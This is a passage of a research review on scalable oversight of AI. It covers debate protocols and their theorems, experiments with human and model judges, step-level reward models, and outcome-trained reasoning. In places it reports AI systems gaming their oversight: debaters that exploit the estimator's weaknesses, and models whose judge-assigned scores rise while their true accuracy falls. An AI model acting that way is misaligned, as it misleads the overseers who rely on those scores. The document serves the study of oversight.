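2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too low, too high or about right. She then divides the claim into a few sub-claims.
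3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how errors in them might go together.
4. Alice chooses one sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim.

Apart from a small payment for agreeing with Bob's first estimate, Alice earns her reward by catching Bob in an inconsistency. In the round with k rounds still to go, she gets

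rᵏ × a × (result implied by Bob's new probabilities − Bob's earlier estimate)

Here, a is 1 if she said that the earlier estimate was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she accepted it. The number r is less than 1, so the rewards grow as the debate goes on. In the last round, the person's judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

Bob can respond to the flawed 100-step argument by saying that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. He then gives the conclusion no chance of being right and each step a 99% chance. Alice has to show that one of these numbers is wrong. But she doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she will almost certainly choose a true step. Bob's estimate for that step is off by only one percentage point, so she earns very little.

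Unfortunately, Bob can say exactly the same thing about a correct 100-step argument. He would be completely wrong about the conclusion, but only one percentage point off on each step. To rule this out, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* requires the division to be stable. Suppose that each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, and that the errors may be related in any way. A division is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

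P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

For an argument in which all 100 steps must be right, ρ is 100, because if each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the errors can be arranged so that one step is always wrong and the conclusion always fails. Now suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. For that to happen every time, each favourable study would need a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is only 4.

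The main theorem has two parts, for a debate in which Alice's divisions go d levels deep:

- **Honest provers can win.** If Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and her divisions are ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does.
- **Dishonest provers earn less.** For any Alice, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to p/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where p is the proportion of questions she answers correctly. He can make η smaller by using more computation.

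An Alice who is wrong about a tenth of the questions therefore loses about a tenth of the reward she could have had. The second part is true even if her divisions are unstable or contain sub-claims that nobody can answer. Without stability, the method may reject good arguments, but it still doesn't reward bad ones on average. (The version of July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability differently.)

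### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it gives no practical way to find him. The proof constructs him step by step from the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. Developers would have to hope that training produces something close to him.

Bob's size also grows very quickly with the number of sub-claims in each division, q. It scales with 2³ᵠ, which is 64 for two sub-claims and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 100, so Alice would have to divide a long argument into a few pieces at a time. That still takes many debates if every step of the argument must be right. If she divides it in two and keeps halving the pieces, each division has a ρ of 2, and after seven levels ρᵈ is 128. Developers would then need on the order of 128 debates to get a useful training signal, about as many as there are steps.

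Alice must also be able to answer every sub-claim in her own division. Debate can reward her for using a decomposition she already knows, but it doesn't give her one she has never found. This is similar to the need for coverage in the previous section.

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that introduced the method. But she commented that it should not substantially change people's views about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive decomposition. In her view, it was always possible to avoid rewarding obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be one, and the hard part was accepting the honest arguments that look just like them. She did not think the new method solved the examples in the 2020 post.

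Her objection seems right for long chains of reasoning. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* acknowledges that the method rejects some correct arguments. It suggests that debaters could support mathematical claims with proofs that a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that a stable argument exists whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence. A judge would still have to know that the pieces were independent, and not, for example, ten studies that all use the same faulty dataset.

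### How many steps someone has to check

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees. One debater, Alice, divides her claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. The other, Bob, first calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with more weight on those that matter more, and the debate continues from there. A person judges the last claim.

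Bob needs to understand the argument's structure well enough to give each sub-claim a weight tᵢ, but he doesn't need to spot mistakes. He chooses the weights so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, while making the sum of all the weights as small as he can. That smallest sum is the sensitivity, which equals the stability parameter ρ. If he picks one sub-claim at random, choosing each with probability tᵢ/ρ, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one whenever Alice's conclusion is false.

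In the drug example, Bob can pick one of the favourable studies at random, and he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a bad one if the majority is really against the drug. But if Alice relies on 50 studies out of 99, a single bad one would change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can reject her argument as too sensitive.

A single debate over d levels catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 sub-claims at each of three levels and a ρ of 4, this is at least 1 in 64. About 190 debates would be enough to catch a false answer 95% of the time, although the full tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom. The guarantee holds for every question, whereas the guarantee of prover-estimator debate holds on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

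Li and colleagues then prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Suppose that Bob and the judge can learn whether the smallest claims are true only by asking for human judgements, one at a time. To be right with probability 1 − ε, they need at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

judgements, where every division in the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ. For the argument with 100 steps that must all be right, ρᵈ is 100, so they need at least 80 judgements to be right 90% of the time. Changing the rules of the debate can't get around this.

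The bound doesn't apply to a critic who has some other way to tell where the flaw is. A good mathematician, for example, knows where such proofs usually go wrong, so she doesn't choose lines to check at random. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

Barnes and Christiano guessed in 2020 that people could trust only arguments small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. The new results largely confirm this and show how robust an argument has to be. Premise 4 is therefore too strong as a general claim, because overseers could in principle trust a division they did not write if its conclusion rests on plenty of overlapping evidence. Many scientific and medical questions may have such evidence. The results help much less with a long plan in which every part has to work, such as securing a network against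 an attacker who needs only one way in.

### Trying debate with people and models

Guan and Hou describe their work as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with language models trained by reinforcement learning. The prover and the estimator both started from a model with only one billion parameters, and they debated multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. Larger models replaced the human judge. The estimator learned to give accurate probabilities. It was updated five times as often as the prover, in line with the theory's assumption that the estimator responds well to whatever the prover does.

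The debates did not lead to truthful reasoning. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or produced uninformative debates. Even before any training, the estimator sometimes failed to output a valid probability. Guan and Hou argue that the models' small size is not the only reason for the failure, because ordinary training may not find the strategies that the theory recommends. Their concern is fair, but results from models this small are weak evidence about much larger ones.

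Simpler kinds of debate have done better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers trained language models on mathematics with another language model as the judge. When a single model learned directly from the judge's scores, its scores kept rising, but its true accuracy soon peaked and fell. Training with debate reduced this problem. The researchers could measure the problem only because they knew the correct answers.

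A judge also has to be good enough to follow the debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one AI system. Debate gave better results on code, logic and mathematics, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. The judges above that level included Claude Opus 4.5, when it judged debates between copies of Opus 4.6. The gap in ability between those two models is small compared with the gap people worry about between overseers and superhuman systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites Engels's finding that debate was the most successful of four oversight games at a fixed gap in ability, but that success rates in all four fell as the supervised system got stronger.

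Evidence from human judges is scarcer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested people on ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debates to 57.6% afterwards. On related topics, it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant, so the study provides little evidence that the benefit extends to them.

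An accuracy of 57.6% is also far too low for judging important work. In the discussion of prover-estimator debate, Barnes asked for experiments with well-trained judges who study each case closely. She also wanted to know whether debate gets the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

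## Training on tasks people can decompose and moving to harder ones

Overseers could supervise steps only on tasks they know how to divide, and rely on the model to apply what it learned to harder ones. If this worked on superhuman tasks, premise 4 would be false, because the good steps would come from earlier step supervision and not from outcome training. (Mixing easy problems into outcome training is a different method; see "When outcome training finds the steps by itself".)

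Suppose that the overseers can solve linear equations such as 5x + 2 = 3x + 10. They show a model how to subtract 3x from both sides, subtract 2 from both sides, and halve what is left to get x = 4. For this to help with harder equations, some or all of the following have to carry over:

- the step itself, such as subtracting 3x from both sides without making a mistake
- the rule for choosing the next step, such as collecting all the terms with x on one side
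- the standard for judging steps, such as "a step is valid if it does the same thing to both sides"

A model that learns from step demonstrations must be able to apply both the steps and the rule for choosing them to harder tasks. If the overseers instead train a reward model on their marks and use it to grade work on harder tasks, their standard for judging steps must also hold on those tasks. The model that writes the solutions must still produce some good steps for the reward model to identify.

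### Longer problems of the same kind

Transfer should be easiest when a harder task needs only more of the same steps. Abbe and colleagues tested this on the cycle task, where a model follows one-way links to find out whether one point leads to another. Every example had 24 points and 24 links, but the model had to follow 6 links in training and 12 in the test. It learned from the fully designed scratchpad, which keeps the globality degree low by listing the points along the path. The model soon solved the 6-link version perfectly but failed on the 12-link version.

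Following the seventh link is no harder than following the sixth. But the model could look back at its whole list of points, and in training that list always ended after six links. Abbe and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to the number of steps.

Their solution, the inductive scratchpad, hides everything except the question and the last entry. Each new entry is then

s_k = g(Q, s_{k−1})

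where Q is the question, s_k is the k-th entry and g is the rule that the model has to learn. Suppose the path runs from a to x to q and back to a. With an ordinary scratchpad, the model writes the final a while it can see a, x and q. With an inductive one, it sees only the list of links and q. Abbe and colleagues also renumber the positions, so that every entry seems to come straight after the question. A path of six links now gives the model six examples of the same small task, and a path of 12 links is that task repeated 12 times. With this design, the model did solve the longer version.

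The inductive scratchpad also helped with arithmetic. After training on the parity of up to 30 bits, transformers could handle 50 to 55 bits, depending on the random seed. For addition, one design generalized from 10-digit numbers to 18-digit ones. Another, which shifted the numbers by one digit at each step, generalized from 4 digits to 26 but needed a less natural input format. The parity design and the first addition design needed random spaces between the bits or digits, probably to train the model on the positions that longer inputs would occupy.

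Someone who can do the short version of a task may be able to design a scratchpad like this. But the latest entry has to contain everything from earlier work that later steps will need. In parity, that is only a position and a running total. In a long proof, line 40 may use a result from line 3, so the designer would have to know in advance which results to keep.

The short version of the task must also determine how the long version works. If the answer depended on a hidden subset of the bits, training on the first 30 bits would not show the model which of the next 25 mattered. Small errors also add up, so a model that is accurate enough for 55 steps may still fail at 1,000.

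These were small transformers that started from random weights. Abbe and colleagues suggest that a model pretrained on many inductive tasks might use the same format on a new task by itself, but they left this for future work.

### Reward models that learned from easier mathematics

Judging people's or models' steps may carry over to harder tasks better than demonstrating steps does, if a step is easier to judge than to find. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* using MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained reward models on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3, then used the models on problems from all five levels.

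Re-ranking solutions with the reward models worked better than majority voting, and the advantage was larger on the harder problems. A language model with 34 billion parameters got 52.5% of 500 test problems right when a reward model re-ranked 1,024 solutions to each. Models of that size trained on easy problems had reached at most 46.0% with majority voting among 256 solutions.

Using the reward models to train a language model helped much less. A 7-billion-parameter model that had only imitated solutions to easy problems solved 28.2% of the easy test problems and 12.2% of the hard ones. Outcome rewards on easy problems raised these figures to 42.0% and 14.1%. When the reward model graded steps on both easy and hard problems, the figures rose to 45.4% and 14.9%. The step grades therefore added 0.8 percentage points on hard problems, or about two problems out of 262. On a second dataset,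 where the best overall accuracy was 34.0%, the step grades added 0.7 points. With a different training algorithm, including the hard problems reduced accuracy on them from 16.0% to 10.7%.

Sun and colleagues also decided when to stop training by measuring accuracy on a validation set that included hard problems. Overseers of a superhuman task would not have such a set.

The language models in that study are far weaker than current ones, so its accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. Later work tested more directly whether the standard for judging steps carries over. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could find the first wrong step in a solution, or say that there was none. The scores below are the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a judge that passes every solution scores zero.

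| Judge | Grade-school problems | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on human marks | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Reward model trained on automatic marks (Math-Shepherd) | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| o1-mini, a general reasoning model | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The human marks all came from solutions to MATH problems. The reward model trained on them scored highest of the reward models on the olympiad-level problems in the last two columns, but it still scored about a third lower on the hardest set than on grade-school problems. Automatic marks based on successful continuations are especially misleading on hard problems, because wrong steps often still lead to right answers. Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% of correct-answer solutions to grade-school problems, compared with 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

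*Hard2Verify*, the benchmark of recent olympiad problems on which a leading reward model did badly, reports that weaker judges accept almost every step. In one case, the judge accepted a solution that stated a general claim but proved it for only a single input. GPT-5 scored 85.8 for marking single steps, compared with 35.5 for the reward model.

General models such as o1-mini and GPT-5 have succeeded at judging hard mathematics. This doesn't show that a standard learned on easy problems carries over to hard ones, because the models' developers have not published how they trained them, and the training may have included problems as hard as the tests. In *Hard2Verify*, the judges that caught the most mistakes were roughly the ones that could solve the hardest problems. Judges also had more trouble spotting mistakes in solutions by stronger models, which is worrying for the prospect of judging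 superhuman work.

*Hard2Verify* also found that three leading models judged their own steps correctly more often than they wrote correct steps, so a judge may not need to be as capable as the model it judges. But this is an easy standard to meet, because if 58% of the steps are right, a judge that passes every step will agree with the human marks 58% of the time.

Developers can make reward models more robust by searching for errors the models miss. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained one model to write errors that would fool a reward model, while the reward model learned to catch them. Their method improved accuracy on mathematics problems by 3.4 percentage points over the best competing reward model, and by 5.3 points on tasks unlike those in training. This training should help a reward model catch unfamiliar errors that the first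 model can produce, but not necessarily errors that only a much more capable system would make.

The standard may also fail to carry over between subjects. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), step-level reward models generalise less well than outcome-trained ones, partly because developers often have to define what counts as a step for each subject. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes many attempts to design step rewards for linear algebra and logical inference. None worked, and the plausible ones differed substantially between the two subjects.

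### When a harder task needs a new kind of step

A linear equation with 50 terms takes longer to solve than one with four, but the steps are the same. The equation x² + 6x = 7 is shorter but needs a new method. A model might begin by adding 9 to both sides, which gives (x + 3)² = 16. Overseers who can solve only linear equations would recognise this as a valid step, because they also add the same number to both sides, but the rules they use to choose steps would not explain why the model added 9.

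Suppose the model then takes the square root of both sides and writes x + 3 = 4, so x = 1. This also seems to do the same thing to both sides, so a reward model that learned from linear equations might well pass it. But x + 3 could also be −4, and the model has missed the solution x = −7. This standard for judging steps always works on linear equations, but it fails here. Overseers who know only linear equations might also miss the mistake when they check the answer, because x = 1 does solve the equation.

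The main objection to relying on transfer is that a harder task may need a new kind of step, and the overseers may be unable to tell whether it does. On a superhuman task, they would be in the same position as someone who has never seen a quadratic equation.

Judges would be more useful if they became less confident when a task was beyond what they had learned. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods for getting true answers from language models without labels for the hard task. One method trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. The researchers then mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions, which have no objectively correct answer. All the methods were about as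 confident about the opinions as about the mathematics.

Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods on political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods gave predictions that matched its political leaning better than its truth. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people use these methods when they have no correct labels to compare with. However, with the larger of two language models, the probe trained on number comparisons was the best method for telling malicious computer commands from safe ones when the other methods had few or no malicious examples to learn from.

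These experiments used probes and short prompts, not step-level reward models, and the researchers acknowledge that mixing mathematics with politics is unrealistic. The results are still a reason not to treat a judge's confidence as evidence that its standard applies.

Overseers could instead set aside the hardest tasks they can check and measure how well the judge does on them, as Zheng and colleagues did. But people may become unable to check tasks sooner than expected. The annotators for *ProcessBench* had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and only had to find mistakes, yet they became hesitant when they weren't sure how to solve a problem. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them reference solutions, which would not exist for a superhuman task. Even then, the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions being checked, mostly because the annotators could not agree. The judge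 could also do well on the tasks people can check and still fail suddenly on the first task that needs a new kind of step.

*VeriGate* (2026) describes a training method that limits the harm an unreliable step-level reward model can do. The method uses the reward model only when every sampled attempt at a problem fails an outcome check, so the reward model cannot override a trustworthy check. But this makes the reward model the only guide on problems that the model being trained cannot yet solve, and these are probably the ones most likely to need a new kind of step.

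*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) suggests that overseers could use debate or a similar method to check whether a model has generalised successfully from its training tasks, but says nobody knows whether such methods work on research tasks that are hard to supervise and have no clear criteria for success. Overseers who rely on transfer may therefore still need the methods from the previous section, although checking a sample of the model's work would take fewer judgements than supervising all of its training.

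## When outcome training finds the steps by itself

Premise 5 is that a model can find the steps through outcome training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a reward for the final answer does not identify which step caused a success or a failure. Useful steps can still emerge because the model attempts each problem many times and the attempts differ.

Suppose that a model chooses between step A and step B, taking each half the time. Its attempts succeed 30% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B, so three-quarters of the successful attempts include A. If the developer trains the model to imitate only its successful attempts, it will take A about 75% of the time. If nothing else changes, a second round raises this to 90% and a third to 96%, although nobody marked A as the better step. The method also reinforces bad steps that happen to come before right answers, such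 as the line "there are 2 days in a day" in the mask problem.

A common version of this method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), learns from failures too. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets the score

(its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two out of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training uses that one score to make every step in the attempt more or less likely. Good steps become more likely because they appear more often in successes than in failures. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. According to *VeriGate*, this is why GRPO can stall on hard problems. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time.

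The best-known demonstration is DeepSeek-R1 (2025), a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that learned to write long chains of thought from rewards for correct final answers. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, describes such training as based on the hypothesis that a powerful foundation model can discover good reasoning by itself from feedback on end results. DeepSeek-R1 had already learned from a huge amount of text before this training, so its success doesn't show how much of the reasoning was new.

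### Following one of two chains

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied a task simple enough for them to prove when outcome training finds the steps by itself. The input is a list of one-way links followed by a starting point. The links form two separate chains of n points each, and the model has to name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. For example, the links q→m, t→v, a→x, b→t, x→q and v→y form the chains a→x→q→m and b→t→v→y. If the starting point is x, the answer is m.

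The model writes one point at a time. At each step it can move forward along a link, move backward, jump elsewhere on the same chain or switch to the other chain. It stops as soon as it writes the end of either chain, and gets a reward of 1 if that is the right end, so moving at random earns the reward about half the time.

Ran-Milo and colleagues first prove that the steps are necessary. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of sequential work before it writes its next symbol. However many layers it has, some chains are so long that it will be wrong at least some fixed fraction of the time if it must answer immediately, or after any constant number of steps. The proof relies on the widely believed conjecture that constant-depth circuits of threshold gates cannot do everything that circuits of logarithmic depth can. But a transformer with only one layer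 can get almost every answer right by writing out each point on the way.

The reward doesn't favour this method over worse ones. A model that usually moved backward, occasionally moved forward and almost never switched chains would eventually reach the right end, perhaps after thousands of steps, and earn almost the full reward. So Ran-Milo and colleagues had to work out which method training would produce.

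They assume that pretraining has already given the model a weak preference for moving forward. On the first step, its chance of moving forward exceeds its chance of moving backward by at least a fixed margin, and it also has at least some fixed chance of switching chains. They simplify the rest heavily:

- The model has one layer, and its attention is linear, without the usual softmax.
- Training changes only the attention weights, in infinitesimally small steps that follow the exact average gradient.
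- The untrained model treats all points alike, and it can write only points, never the same one twice in a row.

Before outcome training starts, the model's preference for moving forward is weak compared with a finished solution, but the model already picks the correct step far more often than chance. With two chains of 500 points each, a random guess at the next point would be right about 0.1% of the time. A model with a margin of five percentage points is right more than 5% of the time, and the assumption requires that margin to stay the same as the chains get longer.

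Given this start, the result depends on the training examples. Let c be the proportion of examples whose starting point is only a few steps from the end of its chain, where "a few" stays fixed as n grows.

**With short examples.** After a training time of at most about

n² / (c × ε²)

the model moves forward at every step with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for any starting point, including ones farther from the end than any in training. Long chains need a very small ε. A model that moves forward 99% of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake in only 61% of attempts, and to reach 95% it needs to be right about 99.9% of the time. By this formula, the extra accuracy takes about 100 times as long, but the total remains polynomial.

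**Without short examples.** Suppose that every training example starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from its end. Then the model's behaviour stays within ε of where it began for a training time of at least

ε² × e^(κn)

where κ is a positive number that doesn't depend on n. Each additional point in the chains multiplies this time by the same factor, so training soon becomes hopeless.

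The first theorem also requires the remaining examples to start far from the end, with none at intermediate distances. Ran-Milo and colleagues think this condition is needed only for their proof, since their experiments also worked with intermediate examples.

### Why long attempts teach so little

Suppose, to simplify, that the model moves forward along its chain but has a 10% chance of leaving it at each step, and that once it has left, it is equally likely to finish at either end. A two-step attempt stays on the chain 81% of the time. A 50-step attempt does so only about 0.5% of the time, so nearly all its rewards come from luck. The last column shows how much more reward the model would earn if it improved slightly and left the chain 9% of the time:

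| Steps to the end | Attempts that stay on the chain | Right answers | Gain from a slight improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 90.5% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 50 | 0.5% | 50.3% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 200 | 0.00000007% | 50% | 0.0000003 percentage points |

Gradient training depends on the values in the last column. At 200 steps, a slightly better or slightly worse model would get practically the same reward, so training doesn't move the model in either direction.

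Short examples solve this problem because the same rule works everywhere on the chain. Once the model has learned from two-step examples to leave the chain only 1% of the time at each step, it stays on the chain for 50 steps in 61% of attempts and for 200 steps in 13%. That is often enough for it to learn from the long examples too.

This seems to conflict with the experiment in the previous section, where a model that had learned to follow six links failed to follow 12. The difference is probably in the information the model can use. In the two-chain theorem, the next point depends only on the list of links and the last point written, so the model can't count its steps or overfit to their number. Abbe and colleagues had to build this property into their inductive scratchpad. Some of the theorem's generalisation comes from this design, and ordinary language models have no such guarantee.

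### The same effect in a language model

Ran-Milo and colleagues then tested their prediction on systems of arithmetic equations, in which each variable can depend on several others and the model has to find the value of one of them. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general language model with three billion parameters, using rewards for the final answer and for following the required format. The test used problems of difficulty 15, where difficulty measures how much reasoning the answer needs:

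| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15, evenly mixed | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10, evenly mixed | 91.6% |

The model in the last row did far better on the hardest problems than a model trained only on those problems. A second model, which had learned from worked solutions to easier problems of the same kind before outcome training, showed the same pattern. At difficulty 20, it got 43.2% right after training on hard problems alone and 84.8% after mixed training.

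Easy problems improved accuracy substantially even when Ran-Milo and colleagues kept the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training the same, so the benefit of mixed training doesn't come just from its greater variety. Training only on very easy problems didn't work, so the model needs a range of difficulties.

They also checked how the trained model solved problems in which the relevant variables formed a single chain. Another language model examined 100 correct solutions and judged that 98 traced the chain back from the target variable and then computed the values forward, an efficient procedure that the reward did not require.

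Ran-Milo and colleagues describe training on hard problems alone as a complete failure to generalise, which seems too strong for a model that gets 52.9% right. That score would be close to guessing in the two-chain task, but an arithmetic problem usually has many possible answers, so guessing would score much lower. The experiment shows that training on hard problems alone achieves much less than mixed training, but it doesn't show that a real language model would stay at its starting point for an exponentially long time.

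Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their theorems cover only single-layer linear transformers on a task far simpler than open-ended reasoning. The negative theorem applies to one family of example distributions and doesn't rule out every other way of arranging hard examples. The language-model experiments use one kind of mathematical problem. Although a Llama model gave similar results, they present the experiments as evidence that the mechanism is relevant, not as a full account of outcome training.

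### Steps from rare worked examples

Subset parity is a harder test of premise 5 because an untrained model has no hint about where to start. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) studied subset parity with a one-layer transformer that can write its intermediate results. They used the same tree of pairs as Wies and colleagues.

When the transformer gets the true intermediate results, it can learn any hidden subset in a single gradient update. Each bit is written as 1 or −1. For the first step label, the gradient multiplies the two bits in every pair of positions by the label and adds up the products over all the examples. For the right pair, the product is always 1, so 100,000 examples add up to 100,000. For a wrong pair, the positive and negative products mostly cancel, leaving a total of a few hundred. One update is therefore enough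 to point the model to the right pair, whereas training on the final answer alone gives no similar signal.

In their experiment with 64 bits and a hidden subset of 32, a model that wrote a chain but learned only from the final answer stopped improving almost immediately. Its attention stayed spread almost evenly over all positions, and extra layers didn't help.

Kim and Suzuki also prove a result for training "without teacher forcing", which is still step demonstration, though it is easy to mistake for outcome training. The model builds on its own earlier entries instead of the true ones, but the loss still compares every entry with the truth. Because early mistakes spoil later entries, Kim and Suzuki add a filter that blanks out later steps until the earlier ones give informative results. The model learns one level of the tree per update, so 32 bits take five updates.

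Outcome training can do much better if the model has already seen some worked solutions. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) pretrained transformers on parity problems with a mixture of solutions. A proportion p were long solutions that listed the running parity after each bit, and the rest were short solutions that gave only the answer. The models had to compute the parity of all the bits, so there was no hidden subset to find, but at 50 bits they still couldn't learn the task from short solutions.

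During pretraining, a model soon learned to write long solutions correctly, but it wrote them only as often as they appeared in the data. The rest of the time it gave a short answer, which was a guess. Its overall accuracy was therefore

p + (1 − p)/2

When p was below a third, the model had learned the method but almost never used it, and it did no better than chance if it always chose the most likely next symbol.

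A simple form of outcome training changes this. In each round, the model writes many solutions and learns from the correct ones. All of the long solutions are correct, but only half of the short ones are, so each round doubles the odds of a long solution. If p starts at 1%, it rises to about 2%, 4%, 7%, 14%, 24% and 39% over six rounds. This passes the one-third threshold, so the model gets every answer right by choosing the most likely symbol each time. Starting from one long solution in a million would take only 19 rounds, provided the model had first managed to learn from so few.

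In the experiments with 50 bits and p = 25%, pretraining on more than 12 million sequences left accuracy at about 50%. Outcome training then raised it to 100% very quickly, and the solutions grew from 1 symbol to 50. If outcome training began before the model had learned the long solutions properly, it sometimes failed even though the solutions became longer. A longer chain of thought therefore does not prove that a model has found a useful decomposition.

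Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the procedure takes polynomial time as long as worked solutions are not exponentially rare. Their theorem assumes a simpler linear model and a reward that checks the entire chain, so it isn't strictly about outcome supervision. In the experiments, rewarding only the final answer was enough for most training algorithms, although one became unstable when the model sampled more randomly.

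In multiplication, outcome training failed when the model hadn't learned the steps beforehand. This happened with seven-digit numbers and worked solutions in only 10% of the data, where the model hadn't learned to carry out the long method even after 38 hours of pretraining on a GPU. With five-digit numbers and the same proportion of worked solutions, outcome training raised accuracy from almost zero to 100%.

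In the parity experiments, outcome training only selected steps that the model could already perform and that people, or a program they wrote, had demonstrated. Outcome training may therefore depend on step demonstrations in the pretraining text, which weakens the claim that it is independent of step supervision. For a superhuman task, that text contains no complete human solutions, although it may contain many of the individual steps.

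Some evidence suggests that outcome training can go further. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a Llama model with three billion parameters on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which came with worked solutions. With outcome training, it soon matched the accuracy of a model trained on worked solutions to all the problems. It then kept improving, and its final solutions looked different from those in the training set. The researchers suspect that the model was drawing on its pretraining, so the steps in these solutions may also have come from human writing.

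### Learning to judge steps from verdicts

Outcome training might also produce models that can judge steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (September 2026) trained language models to check other models' solutions. The checker writes out its reasoning, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then says whether the answer is right. It gets a reward only for a correct final verdict. The idea is that a checker that finds the actual mistakes will usually give better verdicts, so training should favour careful checking.

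Fan and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters on 3,200 solutions, each labelled as right or wrong. Its score on *ProcessBench*, the test of finding the first wrong step from the previous section, rose from 60.3 to 85.2. This is close to o1-mini's 87.9 and well above the 45.3 and 41.5 of two earlier methods that had tried to get step scores from outcome labels, using about 60 times as much data.

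They support the idea with a bound from information theory. Let Y be the true labels of the steps and D the true verdict. Z is the checker's written thought, and R is what the network has already computed before it starts to think. If the checker's verdict is wrong with probability P, then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H(P) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side measures how much the thought reveals about the step labels beyond what R already contains. On the right, H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the verdict before the checker thinks, the second is the uncertainty that corresponds to the checker's error rate, and the third is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain for someone who knew all the step labels. Suppose half the solutions are right, the network can't tell which in advance, and 5% of its verdicts are wrong. If the step labels leave 0.1 bits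 of uncertainty about the verdict, the thought must contain at least 1 − 0.29 − 0.1 = 0.61 bits of information about the step labels.

The bound can never guarantee more than one bit of information, because the verdict is either yes or no. Locating the first mistake in a ten-step solution takes about 3.5 bits if all eleven possibilities (no mistake, or a first mistake at any one of the ten steps) are equally likely. A checker could satisfy the bound by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, without looking at any of the steps. The bound also applies to the written thought and not to the step labels that follow it, which don't directly affect the reward. The evidence that such checkers can locate mistakes therefore comes from the experiments.

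The bound is still useful for predicting when the method will fail. Fan and colleagues give four conditions, which their experiments partly test:

- **The checker can't guess the verdict in advance.** Otherwise it has no need to examine the steps.
- **Training makes the verdicts accurate.** If it doesn't, the bound guarantees little.
- **The steps largely determine the outcome.** This is weaker for AI agents, which can fail because they left something out and not because any one step was wrong. Average gains on agent tasks were only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and one model got worse at one of the four kinds of task.
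- **The model can already reason step by step.** When Fan and colleagues had a model give its labels without thinking first, its score for finding mistakes rose by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it wrote out its thoughts.

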